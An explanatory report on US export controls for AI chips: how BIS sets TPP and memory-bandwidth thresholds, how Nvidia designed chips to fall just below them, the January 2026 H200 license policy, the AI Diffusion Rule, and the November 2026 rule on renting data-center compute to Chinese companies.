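# AI chip export controls and the contest over whose AI the world adopts

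## What are AI chip export controls, and what is an AI stack?

AI chip export controls are government rules that require companies to get permission before sending advanced AI processors, or the machines for making them, to certain countries, customers or projects. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022 and aimed them at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them and has changed them every year since. The US government also wants other countries to buy American chips and build on American AI.

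### The AI stack

"AI stack" is the industry's term for the layers that deliver AI. The bottom layer is chips and the data centers that house them. The next is models, the trained programs that answer questions or write code, and the software around them. The top layer is applications, such as a coding assistant or a tool that writes up a doctor's notes.

A country can depend on different suppliers at different layers. A hospital in Kenya might use a local company's application, which runs on a Chinese model, which runs on American chips in a European data center. Whose AI Kenya uses then depends on which layer is meant.

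The US government divides AI up in much the same way. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to make American AI the worldwide standard "from our advanced semiconductors to our models to our applications" (quoted by the think tank CNAS, 2025). Export controls apply mostly to the bottom layer, partly because chips have to be manufactured and shipped, while a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

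### Why AI needs so many chips, and so much memory

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they do thousands of small calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tensor Cores that Nvidia began building into its GPUs in 2017. In each tick of the chip's clock, a first-version core multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications, so one core did 64 per tick, and a chip holds hundreds of cores.

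Training a model means repeatedly running a huge body of text or images through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Chips have not improved fast enough to meet the demand for this computing. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. They measured the speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips at 16-bit arithmetic and found that it doubles every 1.43 years. If both trends held for three years, demand would grow 12- to 64-fold while each chip became about four times as fast. Developers would need roughly 3 to 15 times as many chips, or much longer training runs, to make up the difference.

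Running a trained model (the field calls this inference) takes far less computing per use, but a popular model has a great many uses, and here memory is often the limit. To produce each new word, or fragment of a word, the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory. Take a model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters every time, stored at two bytes each. That is 140 gigabytes. The memory on Nvidia's H200, a chip that comes up constantly in the export debate, delivers about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes about 29 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 34 fragments a second, however fast the chip can multiply. (Operators soften this by serving many users with each pass.)

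High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. Ordinary graphics memory is cheaper and slower. Memory has also improved more slowly than processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that its size and speed double every 3.3 to 3.4 years. This slower improvement makes HBM a natural second target for anyone trying to limit a rival's AI.

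### Why a few companies are chokepoints

Very few companies can make any of this. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD is its main American competitor in selling them, although Google and some other large buyers design their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not enough to shift the market much.

Nvidia and AMD design their AI chips but rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. TSMC makes recent Nvidia chips on a process adapted to them. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth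 memory (HBM).

Each of these is a potential chokepoint, a stage where a customer who loses access to one or two suppliers has no good alternative. Several are outside the United States, and a US law that applied only within the country would not reach TSMC. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories use American machines, and chip designers rely on American software, so a chip can fall under US law without ever entering the country. ASML's machines are a partial exception because the Dutch government runs its own licensing for the most advanced ones, so the US government has had to persuade the Dutch as well as write rules.

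### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of a defense bill, gives the government legal authority to regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can act quickly because a section of the act lets it issue a final rule without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, as it did with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

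A *license requirement* means the exporter must apply to BIS before shipping. A *license policy* is the standard BIS uses to judge the application. Under a presumption of denial, which is not formally a ban, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review has no such default. In January 2026 BIS kept the license requirement for sending advanced chips to China but changed the policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and for comparable or weaker chips that met a list of conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal isn't the default.

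License requirements attach to an item, a user or a use.

Controls on an item start from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency created code 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Anyone sending such a chip to China needed a license, whoever the buyer was. (Which chips count as high-performance is a technical question with a contentious history of its own.)

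A control on a user applies to that customer wherever it operates. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that need a license for goods other buyers can get without one, and a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who goes on it. In 2015, the committee added four Chinese organizations involved with supercomputers that US officials believed had a role in nuclear weapons work. BIS can also define users by where their headquarters are. In May 2026, it told exporters that companies based in China, or with a parent company there, need a license for advanced chips even at sites in other countries. BIS said this requirement came from rules older than the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

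Controls on a use depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The October 2022 rules required a license for certain items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, or for a Chinese factory making chips above a specified level of sophistication. So a modest graphics card might need no license if sold to a shop in Shenzhen, but need one if sold to a buyer building a supercomputer.

Controls on users and uses require someone to know who the user is and what the use will be. BIS argued in the 2022 rule that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense industry, makes this harder. BIS cited this difficulty as a reason for requiring licenses when Americans support advanced chip production in China, even if they can't tell what the chips are for. The same reasoning supports controlling exports of a chip to the whole country rather than trying to identify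 its military customers.

BIS tries to check foreign buyers by asking to visit them, but these visits need the host government's cooperation. In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy meant to put pressure on Beijing as much as on the companies. If a government did not allow a check within 60 days, BIS would place the company on an "Unverified List", and after another 60 days it would begin moving the company to the Entity List.

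### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first gave mainly military reasons for the controls. BIS said in its October 7, 2022 press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, that it was restricting China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military applications. It cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning and logistics, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses. The text of the rule was more detailed, listing nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also mentioned a different kind of concern, China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

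Three weeks earlier, on September 16, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) described the October rules as the approach Sullivan had previewed, and called it "technology containment".

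Officials have moved between the two accounts ever since. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules a year later, its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) again cited China's military modernization, and the legal site JD Supra (2023) quotes the agency as targeting chips "critical for military advantage". By January 2026, BIS was justifying its new policy on the H200 chip by the need to preserve US leadership in AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on these rules, also takes the broad view. Its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute (processing capacity) they need for frontier AI, both military and civilian.

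It matters which account is right, because success means something different under each. A few thousand smuggled chips might be plenty for a weapons laboratory but far too few for a company training a leading model. Controls that let those chips through would fail at the narrow aim but might still do quite well at the broad one.

### Timeline

In October 2023, then-Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo predicted that updates would come "at least annually" (quoted in Skadden's *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules*, 2023), and so far they have.

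- October 2022: BIS requires licenses to send advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China.
- October 2023: BIS revises the chip controls to close loopholes and extends them to more countries.
- December 2024: BIS adds controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment, and puts 140 more organizations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into three tiers for chip exports.
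- May 2025: The Trump administration drops that rule two days before companies have to comply.
- January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS issues the remote access rule, on data centers that serve Chinese companies, and deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Two aims that pull against each other

Both administrations have wanted to deny compute to China while spreading American technology elsewhere. The Biden administration presented its January 2025 rule as a way to spread it. The rule would have left chip sales to 18 close allies and partners unrestricted, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised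 "secure ecosystems" for sharing AI. Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributes the rule's end to complaints from many countries outside the 18 and from the tech industry, which had sales at stake.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". It promised to share American AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries. On the same day, it warned companies about the risks of using AI chips from China's Huawei and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. In July 2025, a White House executive order aimed to get American AI "adopted worldwide" by exporting the whole stack as a package.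 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells a good deal of American AI technology, had told the Senate in May 2025 that the country whose technology the world adopts most widely will win the AI race.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated both aims in a single sentence when it announced the remote access rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) committed the United States to promoting global adoption of American technology while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

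These goals conflict when the trusted customers and the adversaries aren't different people in different places, which is often the case. An American chip in a Malaysian data center spreads American technology, but if a Chinese company rents time on it, the chip also supplies the compute that the controls are supposed to deny. BIS can require a license for that sale, as it began to do in November 2026, but a Malaysian buyer who has to wait for Washington's approval has more reason to consider Huawei. The conflict is most direct in sales to China itself, since every H200 that BIS approves both spreads American technology and supplies that compute.

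## How does a rule decide which chips need a license?

An exporter determines whether a chip needs a license by using the specifications on its datasheet to calculate whether it reaches the limits in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote those limits in October 2022 and revised them a year later. Each time, Nvidia designed chips for China that were just below the limits.

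### The 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule controlled chips that were both fast and well connected. Exporters measured speed by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it worked on. The threshold was a score of 4,800, equal to 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit ones. The rule applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another. The 600 gigabytes did not include traffic between the processor and its memory, an exclusion that became important later.

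A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the requirement by missing just one. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, left the speed of the AI arithmetic unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. BIS had anticipated software locks that a buyer could undo, so the test also covered any chip "programmable to have" the faster links.

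Slower links make training across many chips somewhat harder, but the chips were still useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote when it revised the test in October 2023 that some chips the existing test didn't cover offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### TPP and performance density

The 2023 test ignores link speed. It keeps the old speed score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and adds a measure of how much of that performance the designer has packed into each square millimeter. The formula is:

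TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so the exporter can normally multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. For the H100, that is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Companies had complained that they could calculate the 2022 score in more than one way, so BIS spelled out which numbers to use. The speed is the highest the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If different number formats give different scores, the highest score counts. The scores are often the same, because a chip like the H100 does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The speed must also be for dense operations. Nvidia's recent chips can run up to twice as fast when at least two of every four values are zero, but the doubled figure, which Nvidia often advertises in its brochures,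 does not count toward TPP.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimeters. If an H100 were cut into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire four of them together. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19, because it has a quarter of the performance on a quarter of the silicon. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quoted an official who said the measure was aimed at "chiplet workarounds" of this kind. Only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts as die area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older transistors.

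The rule sorts chips into two bands:

- **3A090.a:** TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The figure 5.92 is roughly the performance density of a chip that scores 4,800 and has a die of 811 square millimeters, about the size of the A100's and H100's.

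Data center chips in the upper band needed a license, and BIS would presume denial for exports to China. For chips in the lower band, an exporter could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for any objection. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and could use the notification route above it, mostly as a concession for gaming cards.

The table applies the tests to six chips. The speed and memory figures are those Nvidia and AMD publish, except the H20's, which are the commonly reported ones.

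| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023 test | January 2026 ceilings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Upper band | Under both |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Upper band | Under both |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both bands | Under both |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Upper band | Under both |
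| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Upper band | Under both |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Upper band | Over both |

The A800 and H800 had kept the full arithmetic speed of the chips they were based on, so the new test covered both. Nvidia responded with the H20, which it made by disabling much of the arithmetic circuitry in the large H100 design. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the first part of the lower band begins. Its die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 2.9, too low for the second part. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, the H20 could have the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second.

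### Why a slow chip was good at running models

The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a model. The H20 can read a 60-gigabyte model with 30 billion parameters in 15 milliseconds, while the H100 takes about 18. Because the chip reads the whole model to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a single user could get up to 67 tokens a second from the H20 and 56 from the H100, even though the H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast.

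This advantage shrinks as more people use the chip at once. The chip does two operations per parameter for each user's text. In the time the H20 takes to read one parameter, it can do 74 operations, enough for 37 users. With more users than that, its arithmetic speed limits it. The H100 reaches that limit at about 295 users. This calculation leaves out the memory traffic for each user's conversation, and including it would favor the H20. Reading a long prompt and training a model also take a lot of arithmetic, so the H20 is slow at both. It was a poor substitute for an H100 in training but a respectable chip for running models, especially with long conversations and few users per chip.

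American regulators began restricting memory in stages. In December 2024, BIS (2024) added controls on HBM, which Chinese chip designers needed for their own processors. The controls apply when the memory's bandwidth is more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, according to PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a summary of the regulation. They did not cover the H20, which came with its HBM already attached. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The letter did not change the bands in 3A090.

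### The January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule also left the bands unchanged, but it added a second, much higher pair of limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider a license application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total bandwidth includes both HBM and ordinary graphics memory, so switching memory types doesn't exempt a chip from the limit.

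The MI325X is under the TPP ceiling by less than half a percent. BIS named it and the H200 as examples, and the agency seems to have chosen the ceilings to fit those two products. The B200 is over both ceilings. The rule also excludes chips built specially for China, because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. This seems to exclude the H20, even though it has the lowest TPP of any data center chip in the table.

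The rule also caps volume. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, can't exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. If Americans have received two million H200s, China can have one million, a third of the combined total. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises exporters, reads the cap more loosely, as ensuring that at least half the supply serves the American market. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. Nvidia would need to have shipped over four million in the United States to fill those orders.

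The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This may be the hardest promise to keep, because the H200 and B200 use the same kind of memory. IFP estimates that if memory makers can't expand supply, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Using the table's figures, the delayed chips total 2.7 billion TPP and the exported chips about 1.6 billion, a ratio of 1.7, which matches IFP's own figure. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of fixed supply, and the delay would be smaller if memory makers had spare capacity.

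Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications, which BIS previously took from the manufacturer's published materials. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It may test a sample of each batch.

The remaining conditions concern who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that the buyer isn't a military or intelligence user, describe the security of the building, and list any customers from China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass models trained on them to customers the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. The buyer must also screen its own customers. It is strange to rely on this screening, because BIS itself has argued that military users in China are hard to identify. A Chinese data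 center operator may know its customers better than an American exporter does, but it also has more reason not to report them. There is no way to check a customer list that is comparable to measuring a chip's speed in a laboratory.

The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial if someone wants to send the same chip to China from a third country or sell it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

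The rule came with a 25% tariff. President Trump had said that the government would allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but most of these chips are made in Asia, and the rule makes them pass through the United States for testing before they are exported. The government can therefore tax them as imports. Imports for American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses are exempt. The official reason for the tariff, given in President Trump's proclamation in the Federal Register (2026), is that the country depends too much on foreign chips, which is hard to reconcile with these exemptions.

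Morgan Lewis describes the tariff as using the same thresholds as the export rule, but its scope is much narrower. The Cargo Systems Messaging Service, which sends US Customs notices to importers, gives two small windows:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second.
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second.

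The H200 falls in one and the MI325X in the other, which EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports was intentional. The H100 falls in neither because its memory is too slow.

### Chips made outside the United States

BIS controls chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, and in October 2022 it added a version of the rule for advanced computing. This version applies to a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 limits if the maker used certain American technology or software, or made the chip in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. The chip must also be going to a destination the rule covers, which at first mainly meant China. BIS added more countries in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule made the coverage worldwide. BIS deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide coverage, and Morrison Foerster considers that a major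 development in itself.

The 2022 rule covers designs as well as finished chips. Suppose a Shanghai company uses American software to design a chip above the limits and wants TSMC to manufacture it. The company needs a US license to send the design out of China. If it sends the files without one, TSMC breaks US law by working on them.

All of this depends on the foundry knowing what it is making. A foundry makes the silicon, but another company may package it with memory and other dies, and the customer can lie about the final product. According to reports in 2024, silicon that TSMC had made for a Chinese customer, Sophgo, ended up in Huawei's AI processors.

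BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) shifted the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging company handles a logic chip made on a process of roughly 16 nanometers or better, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. Taken literally, this presumption would treat a modern phone processor as an AI chip until someone showed otherwise.

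BIS (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption. The designer can be on an approved list, the designer can qualify as "authorized" by meeting set criteria, or an approved packaging company can vouch for the finished chip based on its transistor count. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors is cleared, and for chips without HBM the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The packager can estimate the count from the silicon itself, without having to trust the customer's account of how fast the chip will be.

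In November 2026, BIS narrowed these routes based on where the designer or its parent company is located. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean technology newspaper ETNews. The article also reported worries that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies would lose business. Honest chip designers in the affected third countries now face more paperwork because of the change.

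### Should the thresholds move?

BIS has not changed the 4,800 limit since October 2022, while chips have become much faster. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data center chips, the best chip gets about seven times as fast in four years, so a fixed limit becomes stricter every year relative to the best chips.

A fixed limit is fine for some purposes. If the worry is nuclear weapons design, a given amount of computing doesn't become less useful to a weapons laboratory because others have more. Fixed limits are also easy to follow. One of the officials quoted by Export Compliance Daily called the 2023 test a "bright line". Changing a limit can also be expensive. After the H20 letter of April 2025, Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges, mostly for chips it had made or ordered for a market it could no longer sell to.

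But a fixed limit eventually catches ordinary products. For this reason, BIS exempted chips not meant for data centers in 2023, so that the limits would not "increasingly control" them as technology advanced. And if the goal is to keep a lead in AI, the gap between the United States and China is what matters, and a fixed limit keeps widening that gap at a growing cost in lost sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the January 2026 change along these lines in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

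Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change in export controls could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The first figure is 6.7 times the second, the same as the ratio between the H200's TPP and the H20's, so the calculation seems to treat the H200 as freely available. BIS can still refuse any application, but the figures give a fair idea of how much an approval would narrow the gap.

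BIS could instead set the limit as a fraction of the frontier, such as half the TPP of the best chip on sale in the United States. If that chip were the B200, the ceiling would be 18,000, which would allow the H200 but not the MI325X. The ceiling would double about every year and a half if the trend held, so after one doubling China could buy chips as fast as the B200. The American lead would stay the same as a ratio, but a Chinese weapons laboratory would have steadily better chips. The choice between a fixed and a moving limit therefore depends on whether BIS puts the military aim or the broader one first.

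Neither kind of limit works if it measures the wrong thing. The A800 and H800 avoided the license requirement because a designer could escape the whole test by slowing the links between chips, and the H20 avoided it because the test did not measure memory. Raising or lowering the 4,800 threshold on a schedule would not have fixed either problem. The volume cap in the January 2026 rule is better in this respect, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, which a per-chip limit does not prevent.

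The cap also adjusts automatically, rising with American purchases of the same chip. As American customers switch to newer models, they will stop buying H200s and China's allowance will stop growing, which may not be what the cap's designers intended. Unless BIS raises the two ceilings to allow a newer chip, the opening it made in January 2026 will gradually close.

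## How do the rules reach data centers outside China?

The limits in 3A090 apply when someone ships a chip. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. Its engineers would upload data and code, train a model there and download the result, without any chip entering China. Until November 2026, American export law mostly allowed this.

The gap is older than the AI chip controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. An export meant sending someone hardware, software or technology, and a customer who only used a distant computer received none of these.

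Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to the foreign sites of companies headquartered in China, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, therefore needed a license to buy H100s but could rent them from a Singaporean company without one. In May 2025, BIS warned that a provider might need a license if it knew its customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

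### How much did Chinese companies rent?

Most of the published numbers come from individual deals. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in Indonesia. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured much of the capacity of Datasection, a Japanese operator with about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka. In March 2026, the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia.

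If Chinese customers got all of those chips, and each was as fast as a B200, the three deals would total about 53,000 chips and 1.9 billion TPP, equivalent to about 121,000 H100s. The reporters relied on documents and people who knew about the deals, so these are counts of chips that customers had arranged to use. Some may have arrived late or not at all, and the totals leave out deals that no journalist heard about.

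Another approach starts from what the companies that rent out chips spent. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. If each chip, with its share of the server, cost between $35,000 and $70,000, that would buy roughly 170,000 to 340,000 chips. But nobody outside the company knows how many of those chips Chinese customers rented, so this is an upper limit for one supplier.

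Neither approach gives a total, but it seems clear that Chinese companies were renting, or planning to rent, tens of thousands of chips, enough to train large models.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's answer was to limit how many chips most countries could get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country:

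- **Top tier:** the United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could get chips without a quantity limit.
- **Middle tier:** most of the world, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, Poland and Switzerland. Buyers there faced caps.
- **Bottom tier:** China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. BIS would continue to presume denial.

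A middle-tier country had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit.

| Route | Limit | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---:|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Company approved for one country | 5.06 billion TPP by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
| Company approved worldwide | 7% of the company's own AI compute in any one middle-tier country | No fixed number |

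The small-order exception let "limited amounts of compute" go to any country outside the arms-embargoed group, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* says a buyer could split its allowance into any number of shipments.

Worldwide approval let companies from the United States and the top tier build data centers in many countries with "a single authorization", in the words of Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce issues interim final rule*. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI compute in top-tier countries, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies in the middle tier could apply for approval one country at a time.

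Both kinds of approved company had to meet security standards. These included FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data, along with requirements for staff, buildings and suppliers. BIS was offering a trade, in which an operator that accepted American security rules could have far more chips. (The rule also covered the weights of some closed AI models.)

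The caps would have limited renting indirectly, by limiting how many chips each country had for Chinese companies to rent. The 36,000 B200s in the ByteDance plan, at 36,000 TPP each, come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 1.6 times what Malaysia could have received under ordinary licenses in three years. An operator would have needed approval, and faced American scrutiny, to build anything of that size.

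But a Malaysian hospital network drew on the same national allowance as a company renting chips to Beijing. The rule also capped countries with no record of diverting chips. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, including Germany but not Poland, were in the top tier, so the rule divided a single market. The European Commission argued that EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits. Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and Oracle, which rents out Nvidia chips, also attacked it. Microsoft argued that caps would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. All three companies had sales at stake.

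When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it removed the caps but did not replace them with any rule on renting. Some companies thought the 2023 headquarters test no longer applied either, because the AI Diffusion Rule had restated it. Crowell & Moring describes the guidance that BIS issued on May 31, 2026 as a response to this confusion.

### The remote access rule, step by step

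The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026. The rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it (RIN 0694-AK50). It adds an end-use control, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and a separate license requirement for five countries.

Section 744.24 applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to one if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and BIS can infer it if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter that sells 5,000 chips to a new company with no visible customers therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will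 use the chips.

The headquarters test determines which companies count as Chinese. It covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, including ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. It also covers access through a middleman. Data centers and exporters have to check who directly and indirectly owns their customers. The test is clear for a subsidiary, but less clear for a startup whose founders move its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore and keep their engineers in China.

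The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Under the EAR, a change in an item's use within a foreign country can count as a "transfer", even if the item stays where it is. So a data center that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a license if it later starts renting a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. An operator also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

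BIS will review these applications case by case. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product a user sees, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption helps companies like TikTok but may be hard to police, because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model.

### How much compute is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each or about 333 B200s at 36,000 each. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer would cross the threshold with its fifth rack. The reported ByteDance plan is about 108 times the threshold, and even the INF Tech deal is about seven times.

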